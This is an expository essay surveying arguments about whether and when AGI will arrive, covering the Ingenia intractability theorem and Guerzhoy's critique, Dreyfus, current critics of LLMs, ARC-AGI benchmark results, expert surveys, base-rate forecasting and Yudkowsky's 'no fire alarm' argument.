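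One of their conclusions is that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". This can be true even of an AI that is rarely wrong. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations that are each described by 1,000 bits, so an AI that made a mistake in one situation in a billion would still be wrong in about 10²⁹² of them.

They also treat "human-like" and "human-level" as one target, although the theorem concerns only human-like behaviour and the definitions of AGI in the first section concern ability. A chess program can win without being human-like, by finding moves no person would consider. Developers also no longer train models only on examples of what people do. In reinforcement learning, models also learn from the grader's scores, which contain information that Ingenia's samples do not.

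Van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. In the abstract, they warn psychologists about a field with a history of "conflating artifacts for theories of cognition, or even minds themselves", and recommend studying the scope and limits of computational models. The abstract does not mention the theorem or intractability. In an announcement by Radboud University, van Rooij said that researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". Psychologists could accept this advice even if the theorem were wrong. A system that matched everything people do could be AGI and still be a poor theory of the mind, because it might work so differently inside that it explained nothing about them.

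### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof fails to establish its main claim because the letter D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, and the learning method has to succeed on every one. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on the distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, and the reduction would then break down.

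To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so photographs can replace situations and labels can replace behaviours. The proof would then show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. In case their success is attributed to luck, Guerzhoy adds a task for which that explanation is not credible, which is learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

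Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn *every* distribution of this kind. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular case is hard. The guest-list puzzle, for example, is NP-hard in general, but if each condition offers two ways to satisfy it instead of three, the puzzle becomes 2-SAT, which computers can solve quickly.

This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's favourable conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data and a low pass mark do make her task easier than a real engineer's, but it is harder in another way, because she has to find a method that works for every distribution, while a real engineer's method only has to work for human behaviour.

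The objection seems to me decisive in one respect only, if "decisive" means that the theorem does not prove what its abstract announces.

 Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown the opposite, that human behaviour *can* be learned in feasible time.

### Possible repairs

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have answered Guerzhoy in print, although his reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. They do consider it important that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement excludes very little. It still allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would produce.

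A more promising repair relies on people's ability to follow instructions. With pen and paper, a person could carry out almost any algorithm, including ones that scramble information beyond recovery, so perhaps parts of human behaviour are unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers someone who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers that is used only once. No learning method could predict the encrypted text without the pad. But nobody would expect another person to predict it either, so predicting it is hardly a test of intelligence. If the data included the person's working, or a computer program for the same algorithm, learning might become much easier.

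The low pass mark causes further trouble for this repair. Ingenia's AI needs only to beat chance on average, so it could fail on every encrypted message and still pass easily on ordinary conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem", which is hard to believe. Suppose that behaviours are text messages of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. Nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages are gibberish, so random picking would practically never produce something a person might say. A chatbot that managed it once in a hundred attempts would be far above chance, and today's chatbots do much better than that. (Strictly, the standard concerns what happens as situations get longer and longer, so success at one length can't refute the theorem. But then the theorem can't show that anyone will fail at that length.)

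### Twenty bits with and without structure

A small example shows how much structure matters. Suppose someone made a rule by tossing a coin to assign yes or no to each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. Then 10,000 examples would give the answers for less than 1% of the strings. Any method would have to guess the rest, so its overall accuracy would be about 50.5%.

Now let the rule be a parity function. It singles out some of the 20 positions, and the answer is yes if an odd number of them contain a 1. The learner knows that the rule has this form, but not which positions count. To see how it can find out, take strings of only three bits, and let a₁ be 1 if the first position counts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on. The examples 110 → yes, 011 → yes and 111 → no then give three equations:

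a₁ + a₂ = 1
a₂ + a₃ = 1
a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0

Only odd and even matter, so 1 + 1 counts as 0. The strings 110 and 111 differ only in the last position and have different answers, so a₃ = 1. It follows that a₂ = 0 and a₁ = 1, and the learner has the whole rule. With 20 positions, 30 random examples determine the rule more than 99.9% of the time, and a computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second.

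The difference is the learner's inductive bias, the built-in preferences that determine how it generalises from examples. This learner chooses only among the million or so parity functions, out of 2^1,048,576 possible rules. The same bias would be useless on the coin-toss rule. A learner biased towards giving similar strings similar answers would do badly on parity, because changing a single relevant bit reverses the answer. More generally, the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, though one can be far better on a particular problem.

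### Is human behaviour learnable?

Unlike the coin-toss rule, human behaviour plainly has patterns. Sentences follow a grammar, and chess players follow the rules of chess. That doesn't guarantee anyone will find an inductive bias that suits all human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never know of a good one for AGI, and says only that nobody has proved that we won't.

Training on varied data may supply some of the bias. The review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* treats large pretrained networks as approximations to Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Researchers have confirmed this exactly for some simple sources of data, such as sequences whose statistics occasionally change abruptly. But according to the review, real networks are still far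 from this ideal, and prediction alone is not enough for a system that has to act.

Children are further evidence, because they come to behave like people within a few years, from far fewer examples than Ingenia could collect. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child is born with much of the necessary program. But that inborn program is an inductive bias, and if evolution found one, the question is whether engineers can find another that is good enough.

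Guerzhoy makes a related argument about evolution itself. If producing beings with human-level language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, since a physical process did produce such beings here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the usual view that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a fluke. A simpler response is to deny that producing such beings is intractable. Because of the observation selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described, we can't rule out the fluke, but a sceptic who relies on it makes a large extra assumption.

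### What the theorem assumes about computation

The Ingenia theorem also depends on the assumption that no fast randomised method can solve an NP-hard problem. A randomised method makes random choices and gives the right answer with high probability. The proof turns a fast learning method into a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem, which is a contradiction only if the assumption holds. In symbols, the assumption is NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that fast randomised methods can solve. It implies that P ≠ NP. Most experts believe both statements, but nobody has proved either.

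Even if the assumption is true, NP-hardness implies only that the time needed for learning eventually outgrows every polynomial. Showing that it grows exponentially requires another argument.

Growth rates are in any case a poor guide to how many steps a method needs at a given input size. The function 2^√n grows more slowly than an exponential, but a method that takes 2^√n steps would need about 10³⁰ of them on an input of size 10,000, far too many to run. An exponential method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps would need only about a thousand on the same input. To show that learning human behaviour is infeasible in practice, van Rooij and colleagues would need to estimate the number of steps for situations of the size that people actually face, and the theorem does not provide that estimate.

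A proof that P = NP would refute an assumption the theorem depends on, but a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to prove the sceptics right, because they would still have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

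## The view that present methods lack something essential and AGI is decades away

Many researchers who doubt that AGI is near accept that a computer could have general intelligence, and their doubts don't rest on a theorem. They think that current systems lack some necessary ability, that more data and bigger computers won't supply it, and that nobody knows how long the missing discoveries will take. Others argue from history that AGI is far off, because seventy years of attempts have not produced it and early successes have misled people before. The two arguments are separate, since a missing ability might be discovered next year, and AGI might take a long time for some other reason, such as a shortage of chips.

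### Hubert Dreyfus and explicit rules

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, made an early and influential version of the missing-ingredient argument. Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher, and he wrote the paper for RAND at a time when AI programs worked by explicit rules. A chess program listed its possible moves and the replies to them, and used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to discard the unpromising ones. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote several such programs, believed that people think in much the same way. (Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.)

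Dreyfus thought that this account left out three things people do. One is noticing what matters without checking everything. A chess player whom Newell and Simon recorded thinking aloud first said that he noticed an undefended rook, and only then started working through moves. Newell and Simon estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, which is too few to have found the rook by going through the board piece by piece. Dreyfus explained this by saying that the rest of the board stays at the edge of the player's attention but still affects what catches his eye. He called this "fringe consciousness".

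People can also tell the essential features of a problem from the incidental ones. Newell and Simon's program planned its logic proofs using only the "essential" operations, but the two men had themselves sorted the twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that a program that did this sorting itself would need another program to tell it what was essential, and so on without end.

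The third ability is to leave a meaning vague until the situation requires more precision. Whether a chess piece is in "danger" depends on what defends it, who is ahead and which other pieces are in danger, so a program that has to settle every definition before it starts will reason in a circle. The same problem arises with words in a sentence, because each helps to fix the meaning of the others.

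Dreyfus admitted that clever heuristics might approximate these abilities, so he added an argument about the information itself. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results. But it might matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every such possibility never finishes, and one that works from a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.

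He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas, with a forecast for each:

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Programmable | Already done by 1965 |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Programmable | Done |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, hard proofs | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat the best players of both games and have proved new theorems |
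| Non-formal | Riddles, real translation, distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" for digital computers | Neural networks do all three |

### What Dreyfus got right and where he overreached

Dreyfus was right about the methods of his day. Nobody got good translation by writing down the rules of two languages, and explicit rules never gave a program common sense. He also observed that people learn the skills in his non-formal area from examples, without rules, which is roughly how neural networks later learned them. In a later essay, he and his brother Stuart contrasted a school of AI based on logic and problem solving with the school based on statistics and learning that built today's systems.

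He wrongly concluded that progress on non-formal activities would have to wait for machines "of an entirely different sort", which would not be digital. A neural network runs on a digital computer. Every step it takes follows an explicit rule, such as "multiply these two numbers", but none of those rules is about horses or jockeys. What the network has learned about them is spread over billions of adjustable numbers. A language model also avoids the circle of meanings, because it processes all the words of a passage together and revises its representation of each one using the others, layer after layer.

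He also assumed that a machine without these human abilities would fail at the tasks people use them for. Because heuristics discard some good moves, he wrote, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". Two years later he lost a game of chess to a program from MIT. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by doing what Dreyfus called "counting out", at up to 200 million positions a second. Later programs added something more like the player's eye for an undefended rook. DeepMind's go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions, as Wollowski (2024) points out in *Alchemy and AI*. Wollowski judged that neural networks had overtaken people in three of the four fields where Dreyfus had seen stagnation, but not in problem solving. The theorems of 2026 have since weakened that exception.

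Dreyfus gave no dates, so his view is hard to score, but anyone who relied on him in 1965 would have done better for about thirty years than anyone who relied on Simon. The comparison with alchemy in his title helps explain his position. Alchemists failed to turn lead into gold, and physicists eventually did it by working on the nucleus of the atom. Dreyfus thought AI would also have to work at a different level, so in the terms of the first section he was claiming that AGI is infeasible by a particular method. He remained doubtful when the method changed, arguing in 1992 that a neural network would not generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had a body like ours.

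### Today's candidates for the missing ingredient

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, an internal simulator that predicts the results of the system's actions. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun's fullest statement of this view, describes a machine that plans by trying out sequences of actions in its world model and choosing the one with the best predicted result. It would learn the model largely from video and predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company based on this idea.

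LeCun has also argued that LLMs are bound to fail at long tasks. If each fragment of text has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the probability that an answer of *n* fragments stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 fragments comes out right 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 fragments less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from an error. A model that rereads its answer, runs its program and sees it crash can go back and fix the mistake. If it catches 99 of every 100 errors, the chance of getting through 5,000 fragments rises from under 1% to about 95%. Under this formula, reliable planning therefore depends on how well a system finds its own errors, which researchers can measure and improve.

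Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs stop learning when their training ends. A person learns on the job from the results of each decision, while a deployed model's parameters don't change. Sutton also told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that predicting text gives a system no real goal, because it gets no feedback from the world on whether it did well. This surprised some listeners, since his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a favourite of people who believe in scale. The essay argues that general methods which exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. LLMs do both, since they use enormous computing power but get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

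Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises the complaint he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made in 2019, that recognising statistical patterns is not enough to combine familiar ideas reliably in new ways. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests described below, thinks the main deficiency is in learning from few examples. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so having many skills is little evidence of intelligence if each took a huge amount of data to learn.

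There is good evidence that training is inefficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of players in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of continuous play, and AlphaStar then practised against copies of itself for far longer. Defenders of current methods reply that comparing this with a human's practice leaves out what evolution contributed to the human player. They also point out that a trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Both sides may be right, because a system that learns inefficiently during training can still learn well during use.

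The evidence for a missing world model is mixed too. In the report of a panel set up by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the chapter on robots and other embodied AI argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that passively watching video does not teach a system how to act. But it also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, and that there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied systems with human-level performance.

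Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, thinks it is a mistake to search for a single missing ingredient. Bakshi lists 23 "structural constraints" on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that none can be reduced to the others, so no single advance could produce AGI. The conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody can describe house prices in geological terms, but an earthquake affects both the prices and the ground. Similarly, one change in training might improve several of the 23 properties at once, even though each needs its own description.

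None of these arguments contains a date. LeCun, among the best-known critics of LLMs, said in 2024 that getting the proposed machine to work would take years, "if not a decade". Concluding that AGI is several decades away requires a further reason to think that the missing ingredient will be slow to find.

### The AAAI survey

Many researchers in early 2025 doubted that scaling up existing methods would lead to AGI. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), an AAAI panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by Francesca Rossi, worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and surveyed 475 people. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies.

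The 76% is a share of the respondents who answered questions about AGI, though people often quote it as a share of all 475. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, and only 31% chose embodied AI and 36% the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share chose AGI, the 76% amounts to between 110 and 130 people, who may have chosen the theme because they had strong views on it.

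The question also contains no date and covers only "current approaches". Someone who expected AGI in 2030, after one more important idea, should have answered "unlikely", and so should someone who thought it was a century away. Reinforcement learning and agent scaffolding have driven much of the progress since then, and it is unclear whether they would have counted as scaling up or as something new. The survey shows that most respondents thought something was missing, but not how long they expected to wait for it. Even a dated answer would need caution. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's, and judged experts generally poor at predicting when AI will arrive.

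### ARC-AGI

Chollet did more than most critics to make the complaint testable. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. In an invented example, every blue square becomes a blue line running to the nearest edge. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and counting, so encyclopedic knowledge gives no advantage. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format and harder rules.

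ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and even the goal by acting. The score compares how many actions a system needs on each level with how many are needed by people who are also new to the game. To score 100%, a system has to finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The test thus covers several of the supposedly missing abilities together: learning from little experience, building a model of an unfamiliar world and planning within it.

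| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, with very heavy computing | 87.5% |
| Spring 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best general-purpose models | Under 5% |
| 2025 contest | ARC-AGI-2 | Winning entry | 24.03% |
| 2026 contest | ARC-AGI-2 | Winning entry | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best general-purpose model | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
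| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, also keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

Faisal (2026) gives the contest results in *ARC Prize 2026* and also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

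The sceptical blog post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (April 2025) treated the GPT models' mostly near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that they lacked general intelligence. A commenter replied that models might "grok" the puzzles within a generation or two and jump to very high scores, which they did. The post's discussion also set out in advance what future scores would mean. Several years of low scores would indicate slow progress, a high score would indicate some progress towards AGI, and no score, even 100%, would show that a system was AGI. Other commenters complained that Chollet had since played down the significance of beating the tests. ARC Prize now describes the series as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and replaces each test as systems master it.

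The jump on ARC-AGI-3 also suggests what had been missing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor showing to the test software, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. Keeping the reasoning, and condensing it when it grew too long, tripled the score. Zeng and colleagues went further without retraining any model. They had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. With this method, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99% on the public set of games, though games with a poor first result got a second run and the better score counted.

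So at least part of the missing ability depended on memory and working method. Sceptics can fairly object that people designed those working methods. That objection is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize observed inventing its own shorthand for the state of a game and writing the game's mechanics as logical rules. Marcus, who said in 2025 that models which run code had vindicated the combination of neural networks and symbols, could claim this as further support. He would be partly right, because the systems use explicit symbols, but a neural network wrote those symbols and nobody had to add a separate reasoning module first.

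The contest entries didn't depend on a single breakthrough either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two tests' public leaderboards, and credits many complementary choices in design and training. This doesn't fit well with the idea that one undiscovered principle was holding back progress.

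The tests provide much less evidence about learning on the job. Frieder's agents learned each game by keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, while the model itself stayed fixed during a game. An AI bookkeeper that worked this way could use a note to remember that one client wants invoices in euros, but notes may not be enough to give it the judgement that an experienced bookkeeper has after ten years, such as sensing that a set of accounts looks wrong before knowing why. A game lasting a few hundred moves can't show whether good notes can replace that kind of learning.

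### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) why confidence in AI has so often run ahead of results. Mitchell blamed four mistaken assumptions:

- **Progress on narrow tasks is progress towards general intelligence.** Dreyfus had mocked this in 1965 by remarking that, on such reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.
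- **What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.** Walking through a crowd is often the harder engineering problem, and chess the easier one.
- **A word that describes people describes a program in the same way.** Researchers say that a system "reads" or "understands", and then half believe it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics" in 1976.
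- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** If thinking depends on having a body and emotions, a disembodied program may lack more than its designers suppose.

The paper predates ChatGPT, but its warning about labels still applies. The name "ARC-AGI" is a good example of a wishful mnemonic, since a newspaper reader could easily take a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 to mean that AGI had arrived. The paper's point about bodies matters a great deal for a definition of AGI that includes physical work such as plumbing, and less for LEAP's definition, which covers only non-physical work.

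The tree-climbing comparison is harder to apply now. It suited programs that did one thing, because nothing in a draughts program helped anyone build a translator. A single LLM translates, writes programs and plays unfamiliar games, and improvements to it often help with several of these at once. This is what one would expect if the field were on a continuous path to general intelligence, although it doesn't show that the path goes all the way. The four fallacies are faults in arguments for optimism, so avoiding them removes some bad reasons for expecting AGI soon but doesn't provide a reason for expecting it late.

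### Estimating from seventy years without AGI

A base rate might supply that reason. People have been trying to build thinking machines since about 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. That makes seventy years of trying without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

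m / (n + m + 1)

For the next 10 years this gives 10/81, or 12%. For the next 25 it gives 25/96, or 26%.

An obvious weakness is what the rule would have implied at the beginning. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, repaired this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) by choosing a more sensible chance for the first trial, based on how often ambitious research projects succeed. If that chance is 1 in k, the formula becomes

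m / (n + m + k − 1)

Davidson's central choice for the chance of AGI in the first year of AI research was 1 in 300. With that figure, the chance of AGI in the next 10 years falls to 10/379, or 2.6%, and the chance in the next 25 years falls to 6.3%. Laplace's rule sets the first-year chance too high.

But a calendar year may be the wrong thing to count. A year of AI research in 1960 involved a handful of people and computers far weaker than a modern watch. Davidson therefore also counted trials by the amount of research and by computing power. To see how much this matters, suppose that the total computing used for AI has grown by a factor of 10²⁰ since 1956 and will grow by another 10⁵ in the next ten years. (These are round numbers for illustration.) Laplace's original rule then gives:

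| What counts as one trial | Trials so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A tenfold increase in total computing | 20 | 5 | 19% |
| A single calculation | All those done so far | About 100,000 times as many | Over 99.9% |

The answer depends heavily on what one counts but hardly at all on the size of the steps. With increases of 1% instead of tenfold ones, the answer is 20%. We can't determine from history which count is right. Treating each calculation as an independent attempt is absurd, because nearly all of them repeat what earlier ones did. Davidson counted proportional increases and, after weighing several versions, arrived at a central estimate of about 8% for AGI by 2036.

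The main objection is that all these calculations ignore evidence of progress, since the only fact about the past they use is that AGI did not arrive. Laplace's rule would give the same 12% if the best chess program of 2026 still lost to a ten-year-old. Davidson accepted this and offered the result as a starting point for people to adjust using everything else they know.

People disagree about how far recent progress should change the base rate. A 12% chance corresponds to odds of 10 to 71. If recent progress is five times as likely in a world where AGI comes within ten years as in one where it doesn't, multiplying the odds by five gives a 41% chance. If the progress is only twice as likely, the chance is 22%. If Mitchell's tree-climber is the right comparison, the progress is about equally likely either way and the chance stays at 12%. The base rate therefore supports a long wait only when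 combined with an argument that progress so far is poor evidence that AGI is near. The claim that present methods lack essential ingredients was meant to provide that argument.

### Ege Erdil's reasons for a longer wait

Erdil's case rests more on how much remains to be done and what it will cost than on a missing principle. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast that year, Erdil argued that AI had gained a few major abilities in the past decade or so, such as playing complex games, using language and reasoning through problems. By Erdil's rough estimate, this took at least a billionfold increase in training compute. Full automation needs several more such abilities, including carrying out long projects and acting sensibly in unfamiliar surroundings, but training compute can't grow another billionfold in the next decade. If the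 largest training cluster cost $10 billion, one a thousand times as powerful would cost $10 trillion at the same prices, nearly a tenth of annual world output.

This argument depends on counting abilities, and there is no agreed way to count them. If using language and reasoning through problems are one ability that appeared by degrees, the computing needed per ability would be different. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing needed. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.78% to 99.9% in about two months, partly because of changes in how the software around the models handled their memory.

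Erdil's other main reason is that he expects a weaker feedback loop from AI speeding up AI research, because researchers need to run experiments on expensive computers as well as have ideas. If half the time in a project goes on thinking and half on waiting for results, AI that made the thinking instantaneous would only double the speed of research. Kokotajlo and others who expect a much larger effect think that better thinking would also reduce the number of experiments needed. In this example, a tenfold speed-up would also require cutting the experiments by four-fifths.

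Erdil's latest median, 2040, implies a long wait compared with Kokotajlo's forecast, though not the several decades in the title of the 2025 essay.

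## The view that finding a problem hard says little about when it will be solved

Anyone can use prices and budgets to check Erdil's argument about computing. Many other doubts about AGI rest on a vaguer sense that the problem is very hard and that nobody can see how to solve it. Several writers since Alan Turing have argued that this sense is a poor guide to when AGI will be built, because it depends on what the person judging already knows.

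### Turing on generalising from familiar machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to people who grant that machines can do many things but say "you will never be able to make one to do X". Their examples of X included having a sense of humour, using words properly, learning from experience and doing "something really new". They seldom gave reasons, and Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Each of those machines did one job and was useless for a slightly different one, so they concluded, mostly without noticing, that all machines must be like that. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

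Generalising from experience usually works. Someone who has owned three washing machines can safely predict many things a fourth won't do. Turing thought this reasoning failed for computers largely because the machines people knew had almost no storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare, whereas a cheap phone now stores more than a hundred billion.

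This diagnosis explains how people could come to believe "never X" without good grounds, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about any particular X. It also doesn't apply to sceptics who give a separate reason, as van Rooij and colleagues did with their theorem.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

In *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) collected confident claims of impossibility that had turned out to be false, and sorted them into two kinds. In one, which he called a "failure of nerve", the critic has the relevant facts but does not follow them to their conclusion. In 1926, for example, a professor named A. W. Bickerton argued that nobody could shoot a projectile to the Moon, because each gram needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth and a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. But the fuel itself doesn't have to escape.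 A rocket can burn many grams of fuel near the Earth for each gram that it sends to the Moon, as a Soviet rocket did in 1959. Rocket pioneers had already published the correct reasoning when Bickerton wrote.

In a "failure of imagination", the critic reasons well from the known facts, but nobody has yet discovered the fact that matters. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, scientists worked out how to identify chemical elements from the light they emit or absorb, and astronomers began to analyse the stars. Bickerton could have avoided his mistake by reading more, but the discovery that would have corrected Comte had not yet been made. A researcher who sees no route to AGI today may be in either position, or may be right that the route is long.

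Clarke went too far in the other direction when he concluded that anything theoretically possible "will be achieved in practice" if people want it enough. No failure could refute this claim, since one can always say that people didn't want it enough. The claim also gives no date, and one of Clarke's own examples shows how long the wait can be. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer, but the workshops of the time could not make its parts precisely enough. Although Babbage could see a way to build a computer, working ones arrived only about a century later, when engineers had electronics.

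### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, applied this reasoning to AGI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He was answering people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that AGI was near before working on its safety. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by assuring people that they won't look foolish if they leave. He expected no event to give that assurance about AGI, because people could always dispute what a new advance meant.

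His argument about dates has four steps:

1. A person's sense of how hard a problem is reflects the knowledge and tools that the person has now.
2. Until someone solves the problem, nobody can see all the remaining steps or count them.
3. Researchers will therefore tend to say "I don't see how to do it" both fifty years before success and two years before.
4. So the fact that they say it cannot justify confidence that success is decades away.

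One of his examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, though they achieved it in 1903.

Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes before one student can do in a week what the whole field could once barely do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. But companies don't pay their best researchers to repeat what has become easy, so those researchers always work on things that are hard with the current tools. If they wait for their work to feel easy before concluding that AGI is near, they may not reach that conclusion until after AGI arrives.

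Most experts also know less than the people who are furthest ahead, and what those people know determines when the problem is solved. A researcher at one company may see no route because the rival that found one has not published it.

Yudkowsky suspected that many confident forecasts of a long wait had no worked-out model behind them. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%. Systems reached about 90% in 2019, so the forecast seems to have held, but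 by less than a year.

The silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. He asked for the least impressive thing, which requires knowing almost exactly where the limit of progress will lie. Someone with no idea how tall the tallest building of 2028 will be can still be sure that it won't reach the Moon, but that is because they know how far away the Moon is. Researchers who are equally sure about AGI need some estimate of how far away it is, which their sense of difficulty does not give them.

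### "Artificial Addition"

Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky told a parable about how a method can make a problem seem harder than it is. In *Artificial Addition* (2007), people are born able to add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators use tables of sums that experts type in by hand, covering numbers up to about a hundred. Progress on numbers around two hundred is slow, and the leading experts expect to wait at least a century for a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

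The experts are right that addition is hard if every sum has to be typed in. A table of every sum of two numbers up to 100 has about 10,000 entries. A table up to 1,000 has about a million, and each further digit multiplies the number of entries by a hundred. But a child who knows how to carry needs only the hundred sums of single digits to add numbers of any length. The experts correctly judged how hard it is to type in the tables, but they mistook this for the difficulty of addition itself.

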